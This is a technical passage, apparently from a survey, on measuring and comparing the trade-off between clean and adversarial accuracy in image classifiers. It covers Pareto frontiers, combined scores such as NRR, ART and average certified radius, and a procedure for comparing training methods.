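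| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

At 2/255, all four new models dominate their CTBENCH counterparts. The new CROWN-IBP and SABR models also dominate the originally published ones, so these methods could gain certified accuracy without losing clean accuracy. CROWN-IBP had looked outdated in CTBENCH, where it was 11.2 points behind MTL-IBP on clean accuracy and 7.3 behind on certified accuracy. After the new search, it is about 3.5 points behind on each.

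The weight on clean loss, $\kappa$, was one reason. Mao and colleagues tried values up to 0.3 and chose 0 for both IBP and CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10. Kaulen and colleagues found that $\kappa$ was highly important for both methods and that IBP did better with more weight on clean loss than earlier work had used.

At 8/255, the new results reduce MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in clean accuracy from 5.77 to 3.20 points, with certified accuracy practically equal. Another IBP model from the same search has 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, 1.59 and 0.18 points behind MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP still leads, but much of its earlier lead came from comparing it with an IBP model that was poorly placed on the trade-off curve. Near the peak of certified accuracy, a difference of a few tenths of a point in certified accuracy can correspond to a large difference in clean accuracy, so comparisons there are especially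 sensitive to tuning.

The curves also cross. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined frontier. IBP and CROWN-IBP lead at higher clean accuracies, while SABR and MTL-IBP lead at higher certified accuracies. At 2/255, SABR is generally best for clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP reaches a slightly higher certified accuracy than any other method.

These frontiers are probably too optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, as is common in the field. When they used a fifth of the training images instead, every frontier at 2/255 was strictly worse. They also trained each setting only once during the search, so a setting could reach the frontier through a lucky run. When they retrained the selected settings with three random seeds, some dominated others. They therefore count a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5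 points, the largest standard deviation they saw between seeds.

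## Single scores that combine the two accuracies

A Pareto frontier takes many training runs to measure and doesn't fit in a row of a results table, so many papers combine clean and robust accuracy into one number and rank methods by that. Any such formula determines how many points of robust accuracy make up for losing one point of clean accuracy, but most papers that use these scores never state that number.

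### The exchange rate inside a formula

Take any score $S(c, r)$ that rises with clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $r$. A small loss of clean accuracy leaves the score unchanged if robust accuracy rises by just enough to compensate. The amount needed per point of clean accuracy is

$$\text{value of one clean point} = \frac{\partial S / \partial c}{\partial S / \partial r}$$

measured in points of robust accuracy. For the harmonic mean, $H = 2cr/(c+r)$, the two derivatives are $2r^2/(c+r)^2$ and $2c^2/(c+r)^2$, so the value is $(r/c)^2$. The last column below gives the values for a typical robust CIFAR-10 model, with 82% clean and 51% robust accuracy.

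| Score | Formula | Value of one clean point | At 82% and 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | $(c+r)/2$ | $1$ | 1 |
| Weighted mean | $(1-w)\,c + w\,r$ | $(1-w)/w$ | 0.25 if $w = 0.8$ |
| Geometric mean | $\sqrt{cr}$ | $r/c$ | 0.62 |
| Harmonic mean | $2cr/(c+r)$ | $(r/c)^2$ | 0.39 |
| Robust accuracy alone | $r$ | $0$ | 0 |

The weighted mean is the easiest to interpret. With $w = p$, it equals the expected accuracy calculated earlier, when attackers tamper with a share $p$ of the pictures. The plain mean is therefore right for someone who expects attacks on half of all pictures. The harmonic mean doesn't correspond to any one attack rate, because its relative weights depend on the accuracies. Near 82% clean and 51% robust accuracy, it gives small changes the same relative weights as a weighted mean with $w = 0.72$. Near 91% and 27%, the matching $w$ is 0.92.

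The harmonic mean goes by several names, including the Harmonic Robustness Score, the name under which *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) introduced it. The paper chose it because it reflects a very low value of either accuracy better than the plain mean does. For example, the ordinary network on the RobustBench leaderboard, with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy, has a plain mean of 47.4, higher than some robust models, but a harmonic mean of zero. The paper also allows a weight for users who care more about one of the accuracies, but sets it to 1 (no preference) for its own results. Even with that setting, a one-point gain in clean accuracy raises the score less than a one-point gain in robust accuracy whenever robust accuracy is the lower of the two, as it is for every model in practice.

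*Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) uses the same formula under the name Natural-Robustness Ratio (NRR), the name used in recent results tables. NRR doesn't measure balance, although the paper describes a high NRR as a sign of a well-balanced trade-off and a low one as a possible sign that the model favours one accuracy over the other. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 picture the same label is perfectly balanced, with 10% on both accuracies, but its NRR is only 10. A model with 90% and 50% has an NRR of 64.3, which is higher than the 60 of a model with 60% on both.

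### Four best models from one method

Zhang and colleagues' TRADES sweep on ResNet-18 shows how much the choice of score can matter. The table gives both means for most of their beta values, with the highest figure in each column in bold.

| Beta | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Plain mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **91.31** | 26.53 | 58.92 | 41.11 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 63.64 | 53.07 |
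| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 65.85 | 59.04 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 66.72 | 61.59 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | **66.75** | 62.38 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 66.58 | **62.57** |
| 5 | 81.72 | **50.64** | 66.18 | 62.53 |

The best beta is 0.1 by clean accuracy, 3 by the plain mean, 4 by the harmonic mean and 5 by robust accuracy. All four models come from the same method, network and data, so the best beta differs only because each measure weights clean accuracy differently relative to robust accuracy.

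Each score peaks where the robust accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy lost drops below the amount needed to keep the score level. For the plain mean, that amount is 1 point. Going from beta 2 to 3 gains 1.04 points, so the plain mean rises slightly, but the next step gains only 0.63, so it falls. The harmonic mean needs only about 0.36 there, so it still rises at that step, then falls at the last one, which gains 0.33.

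Two of the four choices are close to ties. The plain mean is 0.025 points higher at beta 3 than at beta 2, and the harmonic mean is 0.04 points higher at beta 4 than at beta 5. Zhang and colleagues report a spread of 0.3 to 0.4 points for each accuracy at beta 3, so another set of training runs could easily have put the plain mean's peak at 2 and the harmonic mean's at 5.

A combined score also depends on the attack used to measure robust accuracy, and a weak attack inflates it. For the wider network that Zhang and colleagues trained at beta 1 and beta 6, the plain mean is higher for beta 6 under PGD-20 (70.77 against 68.89) but higher for beta 1 under DeepFool (73.87 against 73.15). *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* evaluates its dummy-class defence with the plain mean and NRR, both based mainly on AutoAttack. A later attack cut the robust accuracy of a leading dummy-class defence by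 29 points, which lowers its plain mean by 14.5 points.

### Means in current results tables

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, the 2025 paper that introduced RPAT, reports both means alongside the two accuracies. These are some of its CIFAR-10 results, all for the same network design, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. KD+SWA is an earlier method that smooths the network's outputs and averages its weights over training.

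| Model | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Plain mean | NRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+SWA | **84.06** | 49.82 | **66.94** | 62.56 |
| ReBAT | 82.09 | 50.72 | 66.41 | 62.70 |
| ReBAT, larger radius | 77.57 | 50.91 | 64.24 | 61.47 |
| RPAT++ | 82.63 | 51.00 | 66.82 | **63.07** |
| RPAT++, larger radius | 79.25 | **51.25** | 65.25 | 62.25 |

The combined scores are useful for judging the larger training radius, which raises ReBAT's robust accuracy by 0.19 points but lowers its clean accuracy by 4.52. Both means fall, although ranking by robust accuracy alone would favour the larger radius. It is better only for someone who values a point of clean accuracy at less than 0.04 points of robust accuracy, or who expects attackers to tamper with more than 96% of the images. For RPAT++, the larger radius raises robust accuracy by 0.25 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.38, and both means fall again. The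 paper advises against using it by default, which is sensible for almost any relative weighting of the two accuracies.

The scores are less conclusive for KD+SWA and RPAT++. KD+SWA ranks first by plain mean, only 0.125 points ahead of RPAT++, but third by NRR, behind RPAT++ and the standard ReBAT. It has 1.43 points more clean accuracy than RPAT++ and 1.18 points less robust accuracy, so it is the better model if a clean point is worth more than 0.83 robust points. This break-even rate is more useful than either score because readers can compare it with their own needs.

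A ranking can also depend on which mean a table leaves out. In their paper on RAAT, Wang and colleagues compare it with nine other methods on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and rank all ten by the plain mean. Their table doesn't include NRR, but it can be calculated from the two accuracies. ADR and TE use softer training labels, and MAIL reweights the training pictures.

| Method | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Plain mean | NRR |
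|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL | **60.74** | 22.44 | 41.59 | 32.77 |
| RAAT | 58.53 | 25.65 | **42.09** | 35.67 |
| ADR | 56.54 | **26.42** | 41.48 | **36.01** |
| TE | 56.45 | 26.30 | 41.38 | 35.88 |

RAAT has the highest plain mean of all ten methods, but ADR and TE both have a higher NRR. RAAT's lead over ADR holds if a clean point is worth more than 0.39 robust points. At these accuracies the harmonic mean values it at only about 0.2, since robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is less than half of clean accuracy. The same formula therefore puts less weight on clean accuracy for a harder dataset, although users may need clean accuracy just as much there. (The figures for the other methods come from earlier publications, so differences in training may explain part of the gaps.)

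In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues added RAAT to the ReBAT code and reported both means. On CIFAR-10, this version has 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy. Its plain mean of 67.21 and NRR of 63.61 are the highest of the twelve methods listed. It stays ahead of KD+SWA as long as a clean point is worth less than 1.4 robust points, so its lead is much safer than a lead on one mean alone.

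### The ART score

Nurlanov and colleagues proposed the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff (ART) score for certified training. It is the geometric mean of clean accuracy and the average certified radius, with the radius given as a percentage of a chosen maximum:

$$\text{ART} = \sqrt{\text{clean accuracy} \times \text{average certified radius}}$$

They chose the geometric mean because that maximum is arbitrary. Their ACERT model with no weight on clean loss has 62.21% clean accuracy and a radius of 41.80%, and their tuned IBP model has 62.84% and 40.70%. ACERT has the higher arithmetic mean, 52.01 to 51.77. If the radius were a percentage of twice the maximum, both radii would halve and IBP would lead, 41.60 to 41.56. Halving the radii divides every ART score by $\sqrt{2}$, so the order stays the same.

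This argument is weaker for clean and robust accuracy, which already have a common unit because both are shares of the same test images. The geometric mean also isn't neutral just because it is scale-invariant. It gives equal weight to equal percentage changes, so a 1% relative gain in clean accuracy offsets a 1% relative loss of radius.

ART scores a single model, and Nurlanov and colleagues use it to choose one from each trade-off curve. On CIFAR-10, plain IBP scores 44.91 with no weight on clean loss, below SABR's 47.14, but 50.49 with the weight that maximises ART. Tuning raises their own method's score from 50.96 to 51.58, so tuning both methods reduces its lead over IBP from six points to about one.

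### Areas under whole curves

A score for a whole method can use the area under its Pareto frontier. With $R_M(c)$ for the best robust accuracy that method $M$ offers at a clean accuracy of at least $c$, the area is

$$A_M = \int_0^{100} R_M(c)\, dc$$

with both accuracies in percent. Dividing by 100 gives the average robust accuracy the method would offer if every clean accuracy from 0 to 100% were equally likely to be someone's minimum requirement (counting zero wherever the method can't meet it). Hardly anyone would accept a CIFAR-10 classifier with 30% clean accuracy, but that requirement counts as much as one of 85%.

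For the full TRADES sweep, the area under the curve is 4,538 square points when the measured points are joined by steps. About 91% of it lies below 81.72% clean accuracy, where the beta 5 model is the best available. Raising that model's robust accuracy by one point would add 82 square points, compared with 27 for raising the clean accuracy of the beta 0.1 model, at the other end of the frontier, by one point. An area score thus favours methods with a high peak in robust accuracy, even though it is meant to cover the whole curve.

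Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used this kind of area in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* to compare seven ways of adapting a pretrained vision transformer to a new dataset, none of which uses adversarial training. Each point on a frontier is a checkpoint from a single kind of training. They saved checkpoints every 50 steps at first and less often later, and attacked them with 15 steps of PGD at a radius of 1/255. On Caltech-256, a set of everyday objects, several methods reached about 25% robust accuracy around step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy rose to about 90%. Varying the training time therefore traces the frontier, as varying beta does in TRADES.

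They dropped the dominated checkpoints, extended both ends of each frontier and measured the enclosed area, with accuracies on a scale from 0 to 1. They did this for five of their six datasets and used the sixth to test models on images in unfamiliar styles.

| Dataset | BitFit | Compacter | LoRA | Adapter | (IA)³ | All weights | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | **0.21** | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
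| CIFAR-100 | **0.10** | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.33 | **0.34** | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.14 | **0.15** | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.08 | **0.09** | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

BitFit, which changes only the network's bias terms, has the largest area on the two CIFAR datasets, 81.5% and 75% above the average of the seven methods. The paper's text assigns these two percentages to the wrong datasets, as its table of areas shows. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, has the largest area on the other three datasets, 24%, 34.6% and 57.5% above the average. BitFit's lead on CIFAR-10 is large enough to be convincing, but the two methods differ by only 0.01 on the last three datasets. Li and colleagues write that simpler techniques such as BitFit reach higher peaks in robustness but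 lose it faster, which a 0.01 difference in area does not show.

Curves that cross can even have exactly the same area. In the earlier example of the invented methods A and B, B is ahead at 90% and 87% clean accuracy and A at 84% and 81%. Which of them has the larger area depends on the clean accuracy from which the area starts:

| Area starts at | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% clean accuracy | **4,791** | 4,647 |
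| 72% | 903 | 903 |
| 80% | 471 | **487** |

A has the larger area under its curve if the area is counted from zero clean accuracy, because its peak is higher, but B has the larger area if it is counted from 80%. The areas are equal when counted from 72%, yet someone who needs 90% clean accuracy would get five more points of robust accuracy from B, and someone who needs only 81% would get two more from A.

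The general form of this score, from the field of multi-objective optimisation, is the hypervolume. It is the size of the region between a set of points and a fixed reference point:

$$\text{HV} = \text{area of } \bigcup_i \; [c_0, c_i] \times [r_0, r_i]$$

Here $(c_i, r_i)$ are the operating points and $(c_0, r_0)$ is the reference point, which must be worse than all of them on both accuracies. Moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (80, 0) reverses the ranking of A and B.

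Researchers place the reference point differently. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, put it at (0, 0), but their two axes are the size of a perturbation and the model's remaining confidence in the right label. Their hypervolume therefore summarises one model's behaviour over many radii and does not measure a training method's trade-off curve. *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which searches for networks that balance accuracy and robustness, puts the reference point at 1.1 times the maximum of each objective. If that maximum comes from the candidates, adding one very poor network can move the reference point and change the scores of all the others.

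### Average certified radius

Randomized smoothing is a way to certify large networks, for which interval bounds are too loose. Instead of classifying a picture once, it classifies many copies with random Gaussian noise added and returns the most common answer. If the most likely class has probability $p_A$ under the noise, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

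$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the bell curve. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so in practice a statistical lower bound from $N$ noisy copies takes its place.

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of $R$ over the test images, counting $R$ as zero for each image the smoothed classifier gets wrong. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it combines clean accuracy, which is the curve's height at radius zero, with certified accuracy at every other radius.

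*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proved that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large ACR. All $N$ noisy copies of a picture get the same label, so with a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $\alpha^{1/N}$. As $N$ grows, this bound approaches 1 and the radius grows without limit. The constant classifier is right only for pictures in one class, but their radii can be large enough to outweigh the zero radii of all the other pictures.

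In their example there are two equally common classes. One classifier is constant. The other labels every picture correctly in 90% of its noisy copies, so its final answers are all correct. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, their scores are:

| Noisy copies per picture | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, correct classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | **0.565** | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | **0.756** |
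| 200 | **0.913** | 0.909 |

The order changes twice as the number of copies grows, and the constant classifier always ranks first beyond 200 copies. The theorem is less of a concern for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 100,000 copies. The largest possible radius with that budget is about $3.8\sigma$, and a constant classifier is right for one picture in ten, so its ACR would be about 0.38 at $\sigma = 1$. The trained models in the paper score between 0.53 and 0.84.

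The bias towards easy pictures matters more in practice. At $\sigma = 1$, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to a picture's radius, although the answer was already secure. Raising $p_A$ from 0 to 0.76 adds about the same amount and corrects a wrong answer. An increase that leaves $p_A$ below 0.5 adds nothing.

Sun and colleagues found the effect in published training methods. The baseline, Gaussian training, simply adds noise to the training pictures. CAT-RS is a later method with a high ACR. Sun and colleagues also built a method of their own to exploit the bias: it discards hard pictures during training, shows the network easy ones more often and searches for noise that still fools it on them. The CIFAR-10 results at $\sigma = 0.5$ include:

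| Training | ACR | Clean (%) | Certified at 0.5 (%) | Certified at 1.0 (%) | Certified at 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | **68.7** | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | **50.5** | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Discarding hard pictures | **0.760** | 59.3 | 49.6 | **38.9** | **29.0** |

The method with the highest ACR has 9.4 points less clean accuracy than the baseline, a loss that ACR alone does not show. The method's certified accuracy at large radii is much higher, so the gain in robustness is real, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues' own method achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's ACR gain over Gaussian training.

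They also reviewed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from 2020 to 2024. Ten of these customised the model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, or the whole distribution of $p_A$ if the number of noisy copies may vary.

ART also includes an average certified radius, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because Nurlanov and colleagues cap each image's radius at a fixed maximum. A constant classifier on CIFAR-10 would therefore have 10% clean accuracy, an average radius of 10% of the maximum and an ART score of only 10.

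### The case for a declared score

An automatic search over training settings needs a number to maximise, and anyone choosing a model has to decide how much clean accuracy matters relative to robust accuracy, even without a combined score. Researchers who keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy give clean accuracy no weight, whether or not they intend to. A combined score at least makes the weighting explicit, so other people can repeat the choice.

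A score used to rank models should also be used to choose each model's checkpoint. The RPAT paper ranks models by plain mean and NRR but picks each "best" checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD-20. For ReBAT with the larger radius, that checkpoint has a plain mean of 64.24 and an NRR of 61.47. The final checkpoint from the same training run has 78.82% clean and 51.09% robust accuracy, which gives a higher plain mean of 64.96 and a higher NRR of 62.00. It still scores below standard ReBAT on both, but by less than the "best" checkpoint does.

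For a particular application, a weighted mean is easier to justify than the harmonic mean, because it trades clean points for robust points at the same rate for every model, and that rate can come from an estimate of how often attacks will happen. With an expected attack rate of one third, a clean point is worth two robust points, and the best model in the TRADES sweep has beta 1, narrowly ahead of beta 2. With an attack rate of two thirds, a clean point is worth half a robust point, and the best model has beta 4. If researchers state the attack rate before training and apply it to every setting of every method, the comparison uses each method's best model for the application. If they choose the rate after seeing the results, they can often determine which method wins. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, RAAT scores higher than ADR at attack rates above 0.39 and lower at rates below it.

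## Tracing and comparing whole curves

To find out whether one training method is better than another over a range of clean accuracies, researchers have to train models with each method at several settings and compare the resulting trade-off curves. An area score can summarise each curve, but curves that cross can have the same area, so researchers need to examine the curves first.

### How to compare two methods

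1. Choose the data, network, training budget, perturbation radius and attack, and use the same ones for both methods.
2. Train each method at several values of its trade-off parameter, adding values until the two sets of models overlap in clean accuracy.
3. Use one rule to choose which checkpoint to keep from each training run, and apply it to images outside the test set.
4. Repeat every setting with several random seeds, and plot the means with error bars on both axes.
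5. Compare the two methods' robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, at several places in the overlap.
6. State the range of clean accuracy over which one curve is above the other by more than the noise.

When methods are compared under the same attack, the attacker should also have the same knowledge of each model. DBAT, for example, merges its twenty outputs into ten. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* reports a DBAT model with 95.01% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 50.31% if the attacker knows the weights but ignores the merging step, and 40.08% if the attacker has full knowledge. Only the 40.08% figure should be compared with results for TRADES, because TRADES has no merging step.

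Equal steps in a trade-off parameter rarely give equal steps in clean accuracy, so it helps to try more parameter values wherever the plotted points are far apart. Some methods, such as DBAT and TRADES, cover ranges of clean accuracy that don't overlap enough to compare the curves directly. We can still compare the robust accuracy each method offers someone who needs at least 85% clean accuracy, because a model with 93% also meets that requirement.

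Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on them. This rule does not consider clean accuracy separately, but it is the same for all methods.

At a clean accuracy of $c$, the difference between methods $M$ and $N$ is

$$D(c) = R_M(c) - R_N(c)$$

where $R$ is the best robust accuracy a method offers at that clean accuracy or higher. Few models land exactly on $c$, so in practice one reads the value off a straight line between neighbouring points.

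The error bars on clean accuracy matter here because a sideways error on a sloping curve becomes an error in height. Suppose the two accuracies of a model vary independently between runs, with standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$, and the curve has an exchange rate of $s$. The height of the curve at a fixed clean accuracy then has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + s^2\sigma_c^2}$$

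Suppose $\sigma_c$ is 0.3 points, $\sigma_r$ is 0.2 points and each setting is run three times. The difference between two such curves then has a standard deviation of 0.2 points at the robust end of the TRADES sweep, where $s$ is about 0.5, and 1.6 points between beta 0.1 and 0.2, where $s$ is 6.4. A one-point lead is therefore convincing at the robust end but very weak evidence between beta 0.1 and 0.2.

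One might conclude from this procedure that method M's robust accuracy is one to two points higher than N's between 83% and 87% clean accuracy, that the two methods are too close to rank between 87% and 89%, and that nobody has compared them outside those ranges.

### ARREST against three TRADES models

ARREST, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2023, fine-tunes an ordinarily trained network on adversarial examples while keeping its internal features close to the original ones. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, it has 90.24% clean accuracy and 50.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for TRADES at beta 6. Neither model is better on both measures, and these figures don't rule out that TRADES with a lower beta would do just as well as ARREST.

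The ARREST paper compares TRADES at beta 0.5, 1 and 6 with ARREST at 30, 37.5 and 45 degrees, the angle being ARREST's trade-off parameter. In the paper's plot, the ARREST points are clearly to the right of the TRADES points, so ARREST has higher clean accuracy at similar robust accuracy. The paper reports the same result on CIFAR-100, and against a combination of TRADES and S2O, a newer method.

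Three points per method are enough to reject the sceptic's simplest explanation, because lowering beta raises the clean accuracy of TRADES but lowers its robust accuracy too much to match ARREST. Consistent with this, Wang, Mo and colleagues measured 87.20% clean and 49.81% robust accuracy for TRADES at beta 1 on a similar network in another paper. That is about three percentage points less clean accuracy than ARREST at nearly the same robustness.

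Three points can't show much about the curve between them. The ResNet-18 sweep gives an idea of the possible error. A straight line between its beta 1 and beta 5 models gives 46.70% robust accuracy at 85.22% clean accuracy, but the beta 2 model, which has that clean accuracy, reaches 48.22%. The line underestimates TRADES by 1.5 points, which is more than the lead many papers report for a new method. ARREST's lead is probably too large for this error to explain, but confirming a smaller lead would require more values of beta. The points also don't show which method is ahead below 85% clean accuracy, or how much each method's results would change in a second training run.

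The same developers proposed a score, ARDist, for comparing a model with methods that have no published curve. They fitted a curve to the trade-off between clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy and measured each model's shortest distance from it, counting points below the curve as negative. On CIFAR-10, ARREST has 90.24% clean accuracy. The curve gives 37.9% robust accuracy at that level, which is 12.3 points below ARREST's, but the curve is steep there, so the shortest distance is only 3.5. The best of the 22 earlier models in their list, LBGAT, scores 2.7.

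Like any single score, ARDist weights clean accuracy against robust accuracy. One point of clean accuracy counts as much as about 2.2 points of robust accuracy near ARREST, but only about 0.4 near TRADES at beta 6. The reference curve also isn't the trade-off curve of any one method, so a positive distance doesn't show that a new method has higher robust accuracy than a particular older one at the same clean accuracy.

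### Points that a weighted loss can miss

Many methods balance clean and robust accuracy by minimizing a weighted sum of two losses. Sweeping the weight traces the whole frontier only if the frontier bulges outward everywhere. The table below shows an invented frontier with a dent in it, made up of three models, none of which dominates another. The last three columns give the weighted mean of clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $r$, $(1-w)\,c + w\,r$, for three values of $w$.

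| Model | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 20 | **87.5** | **76.25** | 57.5 |
| Q | 90 | 33 | 84.3 | 75.75 | 61.5 |
| R | 85 | 50 | 81.5 | **76.25** | **67.5** |

Q never has the highest weighted mean. P is best for weights below 0.25 and R for weights above it. At exactly 0.25, P and R tie, and Q is half a point behind. On a plot, all points with the same weighted mean lie on a straight line. As that line moves in from the upper right, it reaches P or R before Q, whatever its slope, because Q lies below the line joining P and R.

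A rule with a floor can find Q. It is the most robust of the three models with at least 90% clean accuracy.

In training, the weight applies to losses rather than accuracies, so what matters is the shape of the loss frontier, not the accuracy frontier. One can have a dent without the other having one. Training may also fail to reach the loss frontier. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to this last possibility, arguing that a weighted sum of the two losses can't get near the best trade-off because they push the network's parameters in conflicting directions.

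They write $g_c$ for the gradient of the clean loss and $g_a$ for the gradient of the adversarial loss, both with respect to the network's weights, and measure the conflict by

$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,\big(1 - \cos(g_c, g_a)\big)$$

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the adversarial gradient is roughly $g_c + H\delta$, where $H$ describes how the clean gradient changes with the pixel values. Substituting this gives

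$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|H\delta\|^2 - \big(\|g_c\| - \|g_a\|\big)^2\Big) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|H\delta\|^2$$

so the bound on the conflict grows with the square of the perturbation's size. This limits how large the conflict can be, without showing that it is ever large. For that, Xue and colleagues measured $\mu$ while training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found conflict with several networks and attacks.

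However, a network on the frontier of losses would also have opposed gradients, so they aren't in themselves a sign of failure. If no small change to the weights can lower both losses, the two gradients must point in exactly opposite directions (or one of them must be zero), since otherwise some step would lower both.

Their method, CA-AT, replaces the fixed weight with a target angle. With $\phi$ for the cosine between the two gradients and $\gamma$ for the target, it updates the network with

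$$g_* = g_a + k\,g_c, \qquad k = \frac{\|g_a\|\big(\gamma\sqrt{1-\phi^2} - \phi\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\big)}{\|g_c\|\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

whenever $\phi$ is at most $\gamma$, and with $g_c$ alone otherwise. The factor $k$ adds just enough of the clean gradient to bring the cosine between $g_*$ and $g_c$ up to $\gamma$. This is still a weighted sum, with a weight that changes at every step. Xue and colleagues motivate it with the case of equal and opposite gradients, where a plain average is zero and training gets stuck. But when $\phi = -1$, the formula gives $k = \|g_a\|/\|g_c\|$, and $g_*$ is zero as well.

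The experiments follow the right plan. Xue and colleagues swept both methods on CIFAR-10, using five weights for the ordinary sum and six values of $\gamma$ for CA-AT, and most CA-AT points were above and to the right of the others. The trouble is in the attacks. These are their ResNet-18 results at a radius of 8/255 (AutoPGD is the version of PGD that shrinks its own step size):

| Measure | Equal weights (%) | CA-AT, $\gamma = 0.8$ (%) |
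|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.39 | 86.59 |
| PGD | 47.03 | 74.42 |
| AutoPGD | 39.96 | 63.01 |
| AutoAttack | – | 35.17 |

CA-AT's robust accuracy falls by more than half between PGD and AutoAttack. Quadrupling the PGD radius to 32/255 lowers accuracy under PGD only from 74.42% to 70.33%, which also suggests that PGD isn't working against this model. In experiments by Wang, Mo and colleagues, plain half-half training of a ResNet-18 reached 87.34% clean accuracy and 40.06% under AutoAttack, better than CA-AT on both. The training recipes differ, but that seems unlikely to explain a five-point gap in robust accuracy.

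Xue and colleagues cite results under Square Attack as evidence against gradient masking. CA-AT kept 73.44% accuracy, compared with 68.08% for standard adversarial training. But a network trained without adversarial examples kept 70.30%, more than the one with standard adversarial training, so the attack was too weak to support any conclusion. Under a targeted attack that limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation, CA-AT and standard adversarial training are practically equal (53.56% and 53.27%).

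In a later version, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the main table and report smaller gains on CIFAR-100. Because working with two gradients adds overhead, they recommend the method for large networks mainly when fine-tuning small added modules. It remains open whether there is a better frontier that weighted sums cannot reach. A sweep of both methods under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 would be a good test.

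### Choosing between two models at random

Choosing at random between two existing models can fill a dent in a frontier, so the dent matters less than it seems to. If model B classifies each picture with probability $q$ and model A does so otherwise, the average clean accuracy is $(1-q)\,c_A + q\,c_B$, a point on the straight line between the two.

For robust accuracy, let $a(\delta)$ be 1 if model A classifies a picture correctly under perturbation $\delta$ and 0 if it doesn't, and define $b(\delta)$ the same way for B. An attacker who knows both models and $q$, but can't see the draw, has to choose one perturbation for both. The probability of a correct answer is then

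$$\min_\delta \big[(1-q)\,a(\delta) + q\,b(\delta)\big] \;\ge\; (1-q)\min_\delta a(\delta) + q\min_\delta b(\delta)$$

Averaged over the test pictures, the right-hand side is $(1-q)\,r_A + q\,r_B$. The mixture is therefore at least as good as the straight line between the two operating points, and better if some pictures need different perturbations to fool the two models. Choosing between P and R from the invented frontier with equal odds gives 90% clean accuracy and at least 35% robust accuracy, which is above Q's 33%.

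An attacker who sees which model is drawn before choosing a perturbation can bring the mixture down to the line, but no lower. An attacker who can retry is more dangerous. If a perturbation fools only one of two equally likely models, a single attempt fails half the time, but ten attempts all fail only about once in a thousand.

A mixture of two existing models gives a minimum standard for any new trade-off curve, because it requires no new robust training. For example, an ordinary network has 95.29% clean accuracy and is counted as 0% robust, while the TRADES model at beta 6 has 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under PGD-20. To reach 88.64% clean accuracy, the mixture must use the ordinary network for 35.9% of images, which leaves at least $0.641 \times 56.61 = 36.3\%$ robust accuracy. TRADES at beta 1 has 49.14% robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, almost 13 points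 above the mixture's guaranteed level.

Together, the two TRADES models set a higher standard for new methods than either does alone. Choosing between them at random with equal probability gives 86.78% clean accuracy and at least 52.9% robust accuracy, so a new method that reaches 86.8% and 52% adds nothing for a user who can accept random choice. RobustBench's ban on random outputs would exclude such a mixture, but the line of possible mixtures is still useful to draw on a plot.

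### Cheaper ways to get a curve

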